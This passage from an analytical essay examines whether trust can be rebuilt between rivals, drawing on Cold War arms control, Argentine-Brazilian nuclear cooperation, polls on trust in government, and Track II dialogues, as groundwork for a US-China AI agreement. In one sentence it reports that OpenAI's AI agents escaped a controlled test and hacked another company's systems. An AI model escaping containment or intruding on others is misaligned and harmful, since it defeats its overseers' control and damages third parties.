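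The materialist view, that economic decline led the Soviet Union to seek better relations, does not fit the timing very well. Soviet growth was already slow when Leonid Brezhnev sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979, and his next two successors did not change course. North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s, yet its leaders kept their nuclear programme. Decline probably explains Gorbachev's wish to spend less on the rivalry better than it explains his decision to let in inspectors and give up twice as many missiles as the United States. It also doesn't explain why the Americans believed him, since a struggling state has an obvious motive to pause an arms race and resume it later.

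In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner disputes the claim by some of Reagan's admirers that his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. He cites Gorbachev and two of Gorbachev's senior colleagues, who denied that American military power had intimidated them, and argues that American officials were responding to domestic critics of the arms race. Former leaders seldom admit that they gave in to threats, so the denials are weak evidence. But the build-up does not explain why Soviet concessions continued after Reagan's tone had softened.

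### Argentina and Brazil, 1985–1991

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since the nineteenth century. By the early 1980s both had military governments and nuclear programmes that could have led to a bomb, and both refused to join the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Their rivalry was still much milder than the Cold War. They had not fought each other since the 1850s, and neither was close to having a usable nuclear weapon.

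The generals who ran Argentina and Brazil took the first steps. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Before Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, its military ruler told Brazil's president.

Civilian presidents went much further. Raúl Alfonsín, who took office in Argentina in December 1983, proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Brazilian officials were reluctant, partly because their armed forces were running their own secret nuclear programme. At Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985, Alfonsín and Brazil's new president, José Sarney, settled for a joint working group and a declaration that their programmes were peaceful.

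The presidents then visited each other's nuclear facilities. Alfonsín took Sarney to the once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Two months later, before telling the public, Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium too. Alfonsín attended the opening of a Brazilian enrichment plant in April 1988, and Sarney visited an Argentine laboratory for reprocessing nuclear fuel that November. Each visit revealed something valuable and invited a similar visit in return, much as in GRIT. The visits also gave scientists and diplomats on both sides a reason to keep meeting.

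Their successors made these practices binding. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that the Brazilian military had dug, apparently for nuclear tests. On 18 July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and to set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. In December the two countries also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

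The case of Argentina and Brazil is the best evidence that trust can come before a strict agreement. Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Wheeler interviewed many of the participants for *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015), and their recollections show officials growing more confident over years of contact before either country agreed to inspections. Foreign pressure also helped, because the United States and other suppliers restricted sales of nuclear technology to both countries, which gave the rivals a shared grievance. Debt and inflation in the 1980s made expensive military projects harder to defend. Elected presidents also wanted to bring their armed forces under control, and an agreement with the neighbour removed the generals' best excuse for secrecy.

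### The treaty that hid a weapons programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, regardless of what other countries did. It was the kind of unilateral step that Osgood had recommended, and it seemed to succeed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, along with the United States and Britain. The convention banned the development and possession of these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

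The Soviet leadership then expanded its programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

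Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes and described the programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev privately, and Soviet officials allowed a few visits but continued to deny everything. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, admitted to the programme in 1992. He agreed to reciprocal visits with Britain and the United States, but these ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

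Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Nixon's concession was real, but it had not persuaded them. An announced step can reassure a rival only if the rival can see that it has been taken, and from outside, an empty laboratory looks much like one doing secret weapons work.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was at its height when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, and documents that came to light later indicate that Gorbachev knew about it. Reagan was therefore right to trust him on the missile treaty, where inspectors could check, but wrong to trust him on the treaty banning biological weapons. This fits Downs and Jones's finding that states have separate reputations for different kinds of agreement.

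### The freeze in North Korea

After inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, the country announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Clinton administration considered bombing the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and persuaded the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, to offer a freeze of the country's nuclear program. Kim died in July, but his son's government signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on 21 October.

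The agreement was designed so that neither side had to trust the other much at once. North Korea would freeze its reactor and stop building two larger ones, and international inspectors would monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led group would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and build two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. The two governments would also move towards normal diplomatic and economic relations. North Korea would let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made in the past only when a large part of the new reactors was complete.

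Both sides fell short of their commitments. Republicans who opposed the deal won control of Congress three weeks after the signing, and money for the oil often arrived late. The United States did little to ease its sanctions until 2000, and builders did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. North Korea kept its plutonium programme frozen for eight years, as inspectors confirmed, but in the late 1990s it secretly acquired equipment from Pakistan for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb.

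In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about a uranium enrichment programme and reported that it had admitted the programme, which it then denied. The Bush administration and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the international inspectors in December, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

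Critics of the deal see the secret uranium programme as proof that North Korea never intended to comply. Defenders reply that North Korea began to hedge only when the promised relations did not follow, and that the reactors it froze or left unfinished could have produced plutonium for dozens of weapons. There is not enough evidence to determine whether North Korea would have given up nuclear weapons if the United States had kept to the schedule. But a deal whose largest rewards were a decade away was a poor test of either side's good faith, because each could blame its own delays on the other's.

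### What the cases have in common

| Case | Trust or agreement first? | Did those who had damaged trust take part? | Time | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Agreement, then some trust | Yes, both leaders | Under 8 months from Khrushchev's offer | Near-war over Cuba, fallout, Britain |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | They grew together | Reagan did, but Gorbachev was new | 28 months from the test pause | Soviet decline, peace movements |
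| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Trust, then agreement | Generals began it and elected presidents finished it | Under 6 years from the first declaration | Debt, limits on nuclear exports |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Agreement, but no way to earn trust | Yes, and Soviet leaders cheated | Soviet cheating lasted about 20 years | Little before the defection |
| North Korea, 1994 | Agreement, but trust never followed | Partly | Broke down after 8 years | Threat of war, then a hostile Congress |

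Kennedy, Khrushchev and Reagan each helped to restore trust they had damaged, which contradicts the claim that such people cannot. But all three had a new reason to try. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just frightened themselves in the Cuban missile crisis, and Reagan had a new counterpart in Gorbachev. Pessimists could accept these cases and still ask what would give today's leaders a comparable reason.

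Trust recovered quickly when the agreement was narrow and outsiders could observe compliance. The test ban took months because it left out everything that would have required inspections. Argentina and Brazil needed years to reach an agreement that opened their laboratories, and they started on better terms than the United States and China are on now.

Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are famous because they succeeded or failed dramatically. Scholars know less about conciliatory gestures that rivals ignored, so the record probably makes such gestures look more effective than they are. Even in the successful cases, nobody can know what would have happened in 1963 without the speech or in 1987 without the Soviet economic crisis. It also helped that Gorbachev could override hardliners for several years. The Asan Forum's *The Case of Sino-Russian Relations in the US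 Shadow* puts the chance of a Chinese Gorbachev "close to zero", since Chinese officials have spent three decades denouncing Gorbachev for losing his country.

The weapons also differed from AI. An INF inspector could count missiles and watch workers cut them up. AI chips can be counted too, but a trained model is a file that an engineer can copy in minutes. The closest match among the five cases is the germ weapons programme, which used civilian laboratories and ordinary equipment, so satellites could see little of it. Soviet leaders hid it for most of two decades, and their rivals obtained proof only when one of its directors defected.

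## Does distrust inside a country stop it from making agreements with others?

A government that wants an agreement with a rival also has to win over people at home, many of whom may not trust it. Opposition in Congress weakened the American deal with North Korea, and Kennedy's fear of the Senate was one reason the test-ban talks of January 1963 failed.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the people at home whose consent the deal needs, who may include legislators, ministries, generals, companies and voters. Putnam called the range of deals that a home audience would accept its win-set. Two governments can make a deal that will hold only if their win-sets overlap.

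In the test-ban talks, the Americans would accept no fewer than seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. Leaving underground tests out of the ban made an agreement acceptable to both sides, because senators then never had to vote on inspections.

A leader may break a promise by choice, or because people at home refuse to carry it out. Putnam called the second kind involuntary defection. A Chinese negotiator who was certain that an American president was sincere would still have to ask whether the Senate would approve the deal and whether Congress would pay for it. Congress often paid late for the oil that the United States had promised North Korea.

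A small win-set can help in bargaining. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would never accept a term may be offered a better one. But the other side cannot easily tell whether he is exaggerating, and if he asks for too much there will be no deal.

China has a second level too, even without competitive elections. Xi would need the party leadership, the armed forces and the ministries to go along with an agreement, and outsiders know little about what they think. He can probably accept a wider range of deals than an American president can. But few people in China could stop him from breaking one later, so his promise is harder to rely on.

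### How many people trust their government?

In 1958, 73 per cent of Americans polled said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". In September 2025, 17 per cent gave one of those answers (Bell, 2025, *Public Trust in Government*).

A different survey question produced a higher figure for the same government. In spring 2026, 27 per cent of Americans said they trusted it, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. The Partnership copied its question from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but its result would have ranked 31st out of 39 countries.

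Across OECD members, an average of 40 per cent of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43 per cent reported little or none, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). The average has barely moved since 2023, but trust has changed considerably in some countries. In Greece, it fell from 32 to 24 per cent in two years, according to the Greek news site ot.gr (2026).

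The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in late 2025 for its annual Trust Barometer. About 43 per cent trusted government leaders, compared with 61 per cent who trusted their neighbours or the head of their own company. Seven in ten were hesitant or unwilling to trust someone with different values, sources of information, ideas about society or background, and in Japan the share was 90 per cent. Yet the Japanese government had led the rescue of the Trans-Pacific trade agreement some years earlier, so a government can still cooperate abroad when its citizens are wary of people unlike themselves.

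People are somewhat more trusting when it comes to AI. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries in which a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India and lowest in Greece. Since Greeks also have little trust in their government generally, many people's answers about AI may reflect their general opinion of the government.

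People trusted foreign regulators less, except for the European Union. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. People in other countries therefore trust the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, less than they trust the EU.

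In a Pew survey, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI and 47 per cent did not, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua cites a figure of only 31 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, the lowest of any country surveyed. This evidently comes from a different survey, because Greece was lowest in Pew's. Since two reasonable polls can differ by 13 points, readers should be cautious about relying on any single one.

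### Parliaments lose trust and the police gain it

In *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (2025), Viktor Valgarðsson and co-authors tried to make inconsistent polls comparable. They collected 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. The surveys used different questions and scales, and many countries had gaps of several years. The researchers' statistical model treated each survey as an imperfect measure of a country's underlying trust, estimated how much the wording affected the answers, and used neighbouring years to fill the gaps.

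Between 1990 and 2019, people in democracies lost trust in the institutions that represent them but not in those that carry out the law. Trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points and trust in governments by about seven, while trust in the police rose by about 13 points and trust in courts and civil services held up. The OECD's survey also finds that people trust the police, courts, local government and civil service much more than national governments.

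This could help with an AI agreement, since civil servants and technical inspectors would do most of the enforcement. But people may trust these institutions because they seldom make contested political decisions. American public health agencies lost that advantage during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Republicans and Democrats came to disagree about them. An agency with the power to shut down a data centre might lose it too.

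### Sceptics and cynics

Low trust is not always a problem, because some people who distrust their government still respond to evidence. Suppose two people both answer in a survey that they trust the government "only some of the time". One has read its audits and concluded that it keeps about half of its promises. The other thinks that all politicians lie. A good inspection report would change the first person's mind about a treaty, but not the second's.

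Pippa Norris similarly argues in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) that trust is worth having only when it matches trustworthiness, so credulous citizens are as mistaken as cynical ones. On this view, a government that wants more trust should first try to deserve it, and a fall in trust after a scandal is a sign that citizens are paying attention.

Some American distrust seems to be partisan rather than sceptical or cynical. Between May 2024 and February 2025, Democrats' trust in the federal government fell from 35 to 15 per cent, while Republicans' rose from 11 to 20 per cent. By then Trump had been back in office for about three weeks, so many people were probably reacting more to who was president than to how well the government worked. By September 2025, Democrats' trust had fallen to 9 per cent, the lowest level on record. Views on AI regulation follow the same pattern. In Pew data summarised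 by IT-Online, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the American government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats.

### Does low trust sink treaties?

If distrust of the government stopped countries from making agreements, the US Senate should have become less willing to approve treaties as trust fell. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting. The table compares seven votes on arms control with the share of Americans who trusted the government at about the same time, using the trend that Bell reports. (The first figure is from 1964, because no survey asked the question in 1963.)

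| Treaty | Senate vote | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 80–19 | 77% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 88–2 | 53% |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | 40% |
| START I, 1992 | 93–6 | 25% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 26% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 36% |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 23% |

Trust fell by two-thirds between the first vote and START I, yet the Senate approved START I by a larger majority. The one treaty it rejected came to a vote while trust was recovering. Party explains the later votes better than trust does. Republicans cast all 26 votes against the Chemical Weapons Convention and all 26 against New START. Both votes took place under Democratic presidents, so the pattern fits the advantage that hawks have in making peace.

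Seven votes are too few to settle the question, and they leave out treaties that presidents never submitted because they expected the Senate to reject them. In 1997 senators voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that spared developing countries from emissions limits. The Kyoto Protocol spared them, and Bill Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal without submitting either to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump later withdrew from both. Opposition at home may therefore end agreements early more often than it stops governments from signing them.

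An AI agreement might also depend more on people's trust in their government than a missile treaty did. Marc Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that people need to trust the government mainly when a policy requires them to make sacrifices for someone else's benefit. Few Americans gave up anything they would notice when their government scrapped missiles. A limit on AI could cost investors money and delay useful products to prevent a disaster that might never have happened. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) finds that uncertainty and long time horizons make policies especially vulnerable to scepticism.

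### Distrust that creates demand for rules

Distrust can also make people want more regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer, 2010) showed that countries whose citizens trust one another less tend to regulate business more. In the paper's model, people want the state to control companies that they expect to behave badly, even when they know that the state is corrupt.

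American attitudes to AI fit this model well. Few Americans trust their government, but about 8 in 10 say it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, only 5 per cent said that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development.

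The September poll followed OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, but most of the distrust predated the break-in. In July 2023, 82 per cent of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives did not rise after the break-in. It was 55 per cent in March 2026 and 53 per cent in September.

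Other polls found small shifts in the opposite direction. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that the share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. With 1,277 respondents, a change that small could easily be chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent between its early spring and midsummer surveys.

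Some of this distrust seems deserved. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, calls the distrust appropriate after a decade of harm from technology companies. The article also reports that OpenAI said it wanted regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law.

Rules that began in distrust of an industry have led to an international agreement before. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American manufacturers then had a reason to want limits on their foreign competitors, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international controls. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. DuPont also expected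 to sell substitutes for CFCs. An AI company has no such substitute, but if American law limited what it could build, it would have the same reason to want similar limits on Chinese companies.

So far the public demand has produced few binding federal rules in the United States. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI but that few think either party would handle it better. Politicians who don't expect the issue to win them votes have little reason to take on a wealthy industry.

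### Would the public support an international agreement?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in July 2026, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven. The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between packages of rules whose features varied at random. If people choose packages with international rules more often than packages with national ones, that shows they prefer international rules on average.

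They did in the pooled results from all seven countries, and they also preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. Countries differed more on who should be in charge. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to companies, but those in Brazil, India and South Africa did not show this preference.

Wanting to beat China does not seem to stop Americans from supporting international oversight of AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans considered American dominance in AI very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, yet preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships oversee the technology. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should make decisions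 about developing it. International scientific organisations were among their top choices, and AI companies came fourth.

American polls about safety and competition give very different impressions depending on the question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between care and speed. The table compares it with three of the polls above.

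| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| The Straits Times | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the world? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
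| Los Angeles Times | How important is it for the government to compete with China on AI? | Slightly under half extremely or very important |

People choose safety by a wide margin when they have to choose, but nearly half consider competition with China highly important when they can have both. The phrase "safely and responsibly" is also hard to oppose. None of these questions mentions foreign inspectors in American data centres or the chance that China might cheat, which opponents of a real treaty would bring up repeatedly.

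The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested whether support depended on how the questions were worded. It found that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. The institute favours a cautious approach to AI, and its result concerns domestic oversight.

Opponents of a treaty could also appeal to the belief that China is ahead in AI. In June 2026, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, and only 12 per cent thought the reverse (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who think China is ahead could see a halt as making its lead permanent.

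People who fear AI do not necessarily want their armed forces to give it up. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses, contrary to what the researchers expected. Perhaps they thought AI would be more dangerous if only an enemy had it. Hawkish respondents, whom a treaty's sponsors would need to persuade, were also more supportive.

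### What Chinese respondents can safely say

In surveys, Chinese people often report far more trust in their government than Americans do in theirs. In a KPMG study that Axios reported in 2023, 86 per cent of respondents in China were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States. But criticising the government to a stranger is riskier in China, so surveys may overstate the difference.

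Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this effect in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) with a list experiment. Researchers show one group several harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group sees the same statements plus one expressing support for the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with an average of 2.0 statements and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of the second group must support the Party, though nobody has revealed their own answer.

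Support for the Party exceeded 90 per cent when Carter and colleagues asked directly, but was between 50 and 70 per cent in the list experiments. If fear had also inflated KPMG's Chinese figure by 20 to 40 points, the true figure would be between 46 and 66 per cent, which might be no higher than the American one. The inflation was probably smaller, because regulation of AI is a safer subject than the Party.

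Conjoint experiments also give respondents some protection, because they choose between packages without saying which feature decided it. But Chinese diplomats have called for international rules on AI since at least 2023, so respondents who prefer such rules are agreeing with official policy. Chinese answers are therefore better evidence that the public would tolerate an international agreement than that it would press for one. Tolerance may be enough for a government that controls the news and doesn't face competitive elections.

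### Can trust at home recover?

Trust in the American government has recovered before. The National Election Study has used the same question for decades, so its results can be compared over time without mixing pollsters. Bell reports the share of respondents who said they trusted the government always or most of the time.

| 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
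| 22% | 33% | 40% | 44% | 55% | 46% | 31% | 22% |

Americans' trust in their government doubled in six years, before the terrorist attacks of September 2001 raised it further. Bell associates the earlier rise with economic growth. Forty per cent trusted the government around the time that the House of Representatives impeached Clinton on charges that included lying under oath. Leaders therefore did not have to prove their honesty before trust could rise, and prosperity and peace seem to have mattered more than the president's character.

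The increase after the attacks was larger but faded quickly. In polls by CBS and *The New York Times*, trust rose from 31 per cent in January 2001 to 55 per cent in October, then dropped to 38 per cent by the following July. The Iraq War and the financial crisis erased the rest of the increase, and by 2012 the National Election Study's figure had returned to its 1994 level. A shock can make people unusually willing to follow their government for a few months, and an AI disaster might do the same. That might be long enough to get a treaty through the Senate, but the trust would probably fade too soon to keep the treaty popular.

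Between January and October 2001, trust rose from 26 to 47 per cent among Democrats, although the president was a Republican, and from 38 to 70 per cent among Republicans. Over the last two changes of administration, gains in one party have largely come with losses in the other. A new president can restore his own voters' trust within weeks, but national trust won't rise much unless the other party's voters stop losing theirs.

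Iceland shows how slowly trust can return after a collapse. Its three largest banks failed in October 2008. In Gallup's polls, trust in parliament fell from 42 per cent early that year to 13 per cent a year later. Parliament appointed an independent commission, which published a long and critical report in 2010, and courts later sent several bankers to prison. By 2012 the economy was growing again, but only about a tenth of Icelanders trusted parliament. The share reached about a third in 2021, still below its pre-crisis level. At that pace, a government that lost its public's trust over AI in 2026 would still not have fully regained it by the late 2030s.

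## Could anyone other than the rival governments build the trust?

Governments win back trust slowly even from their own citizens, so it matters whether someone else could build it between rival governments. The British prime minister Harold Macmillan helped revive the test-ban talks between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and scientists, smaller states and AI companies have all tried to do something similar for AI.

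### How scientists' talks reach governments

The usual model for building trust outside government is the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Kraft (2018) describes that meeting as a rare channel of communication between East and West. Participants came as individuals and mostly spoke off the record, but information from the meetings also reached the highest levels of government, according to Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025).

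This kind of influence has to pass through several people. A scientist from one country persuades a scientist from the other. That scientist goes home and explains the idea to an official, who has to convince a leader. If the chances of success at these three steps were 50, 50 and 20 per cent, one idea in twenty would change policy. Rani argues in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that such talks may still be worth paying for, because a few large successes could account for most of their value.

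The most closely studied success concerns defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists at Pugwash argued that missile shields were dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 are enough to deter the attack, unless the attacker has a shield that can stop 100 missiles. Each side therefore has a reason to answer the other's shield with more missiles. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) reports that Soviet participants did not accept this argument at first and that their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending missile shields when he met President Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited these shields.

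Rani finds only weak evidence that the scientists changed the Soviet government's position. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want limits, and Rani thinks it about equally likely that they would have agreed without being convinced that shields were dangerous. But *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* reports that a literature review by the Urban Institute found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both this treaty and the 1963 test ban.

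The claim about the test ban needs some qualification. British Pugwash (2025) points to a 1962 meeting where American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed boxes of instruments to monitor seismic activity remotely. The idea may have helped keep negotiations going, but the treaty left out underground tests, so nobody had to install the boxes.

Participants also had reasons to exaggerate Pugwash's influence. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, credited Pugwash proposals with six treaties, in a report quoted in slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Evangelista notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued support from the Soviet government. His list included the Biological Weapons Convention, which that government then violated for two decades. Even if Pugwash helped produce the convention, its Soviet scientists could not make their government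 comply with it.

### Who chooses the scientists?

Pugwash delegates were less independent than the rules required. Evangelista and colleagues describe how the Chinese government controlled its delegation. In the early 1960s the US State Department barred members of an arms control advisory board from pursuing contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. At other times American delegates stayed in close touch with the White House, which made their foreign colleagues take them more seriously. Close ties to a government help a scientist deliver a message, but they also make people wonder whether the message is the scientist's own or the government's.

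Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether scientists can speak freely about their governments. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival government is trustworthy, and one of its scientists then vouches for it. Perhaps 90 per cent of scientists would vouch for a trustworthy government. If governments choose the delegates, 70 per cent might also vouch for an untrustworthy one, and the observer's estimate should rise only to 24 per cent. If scientists could speak freely and only 30 per cent would vouch for an untrustworthy government, the estimate should rise to 43 per cent.

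### Experts who have talked about AI since 2019

The longest-running Track II dialogue on military AI is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Several participants explained their methods at a public event, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak openly. They met over dinner as well as in formal sessions. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail.

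Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considers the memos on failures among the most useful. If each side thinks the other doesn't understand the dangers, each expects the other to rush and so has a reason to rush too. In the assurance game, a state that learns its rival fears the same failures should become more confident that the rival will hold back. However, the memos showed what a group of experts understood, and their armed forces may not have believed the same.

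The experts later worked through imaginary crises, sometimes in mixed teams. Jacquelyn Schneider designed many of the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident. The group also compiled a glossary, published in August 2024, because the two sides used terms such as "meaningful human control" differently.

In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the dialogue, said with some pride that its members had already agreed on this aim, but he did not claim that they had persuaded the presidents. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks of May 2024 instead. The United States had adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022, so if the experts changed anybody's mind, it was probably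 in Beijing. The result was also modest because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, the declaration was not a formal agreement.

Years of expert discussion did not make the official talks go well. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls them "shambolic" in the think tank's *From Geneva* (2026), because the two governments arrived with different expectations. In the same conversation, David Edelman, another member of the American team, says the Track II dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Because governments can disown whatever the experts propose, the experts can explore ideas that diplomats could not safely raise, but their promises bind nobody.

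Xiao said at the Brookings event that the experts had come to trust one another. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she argues that the main obstacles to cooperation are now political rather than technical. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about the dangers of advanced AI but governments have the power to act. American and Chinese researchers also have fewer chances to meet. Xiao wants more meetings online or in third countries, where people don't have to worry that attending will make later travel difficult.

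### Scientists who want binding rules

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent AI scientists from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started them in October 2023. Participants have since become more specific about what governments should do:

- In Beijing in March 2024, they called for red lines that AI developers should not cross, as reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).
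- In Venice later that year, they proposed an international body that could eventually help to enforce safety standards, for example by making access to markets depend on compliance. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out the plan.
- In London in April 2026, they asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would require testing and a delay before release. They wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to the full statement in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

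It is harder to show that governments listened. The London group warned that terrorists and criminals would soon gain hacking abilities that only states had previously had. A month later Trump and Xi agreed to begin an official dialogue, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from such groups. The timing suggests that the warning may have had some influence, but the scientists and the officials may have been reacting to the same new models.

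Some Chinese scientists can reach the leadership directly. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and in July he warned that humans could lose control of self-improving systems, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the dialogues' Shanghai statement that same month, met the city's Communist Party secretary (TMTPost, 2025). These contacts show that leaders hear from scientists who share the dialogues' concerns, but not that any leader changed a policy as a result.

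Scientists can also give rival governments the same set of facts. More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. In May 2026 CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited the report in an essay on relations with the United States. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio said that AI was still advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, so it was up to policymakers to act (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*).

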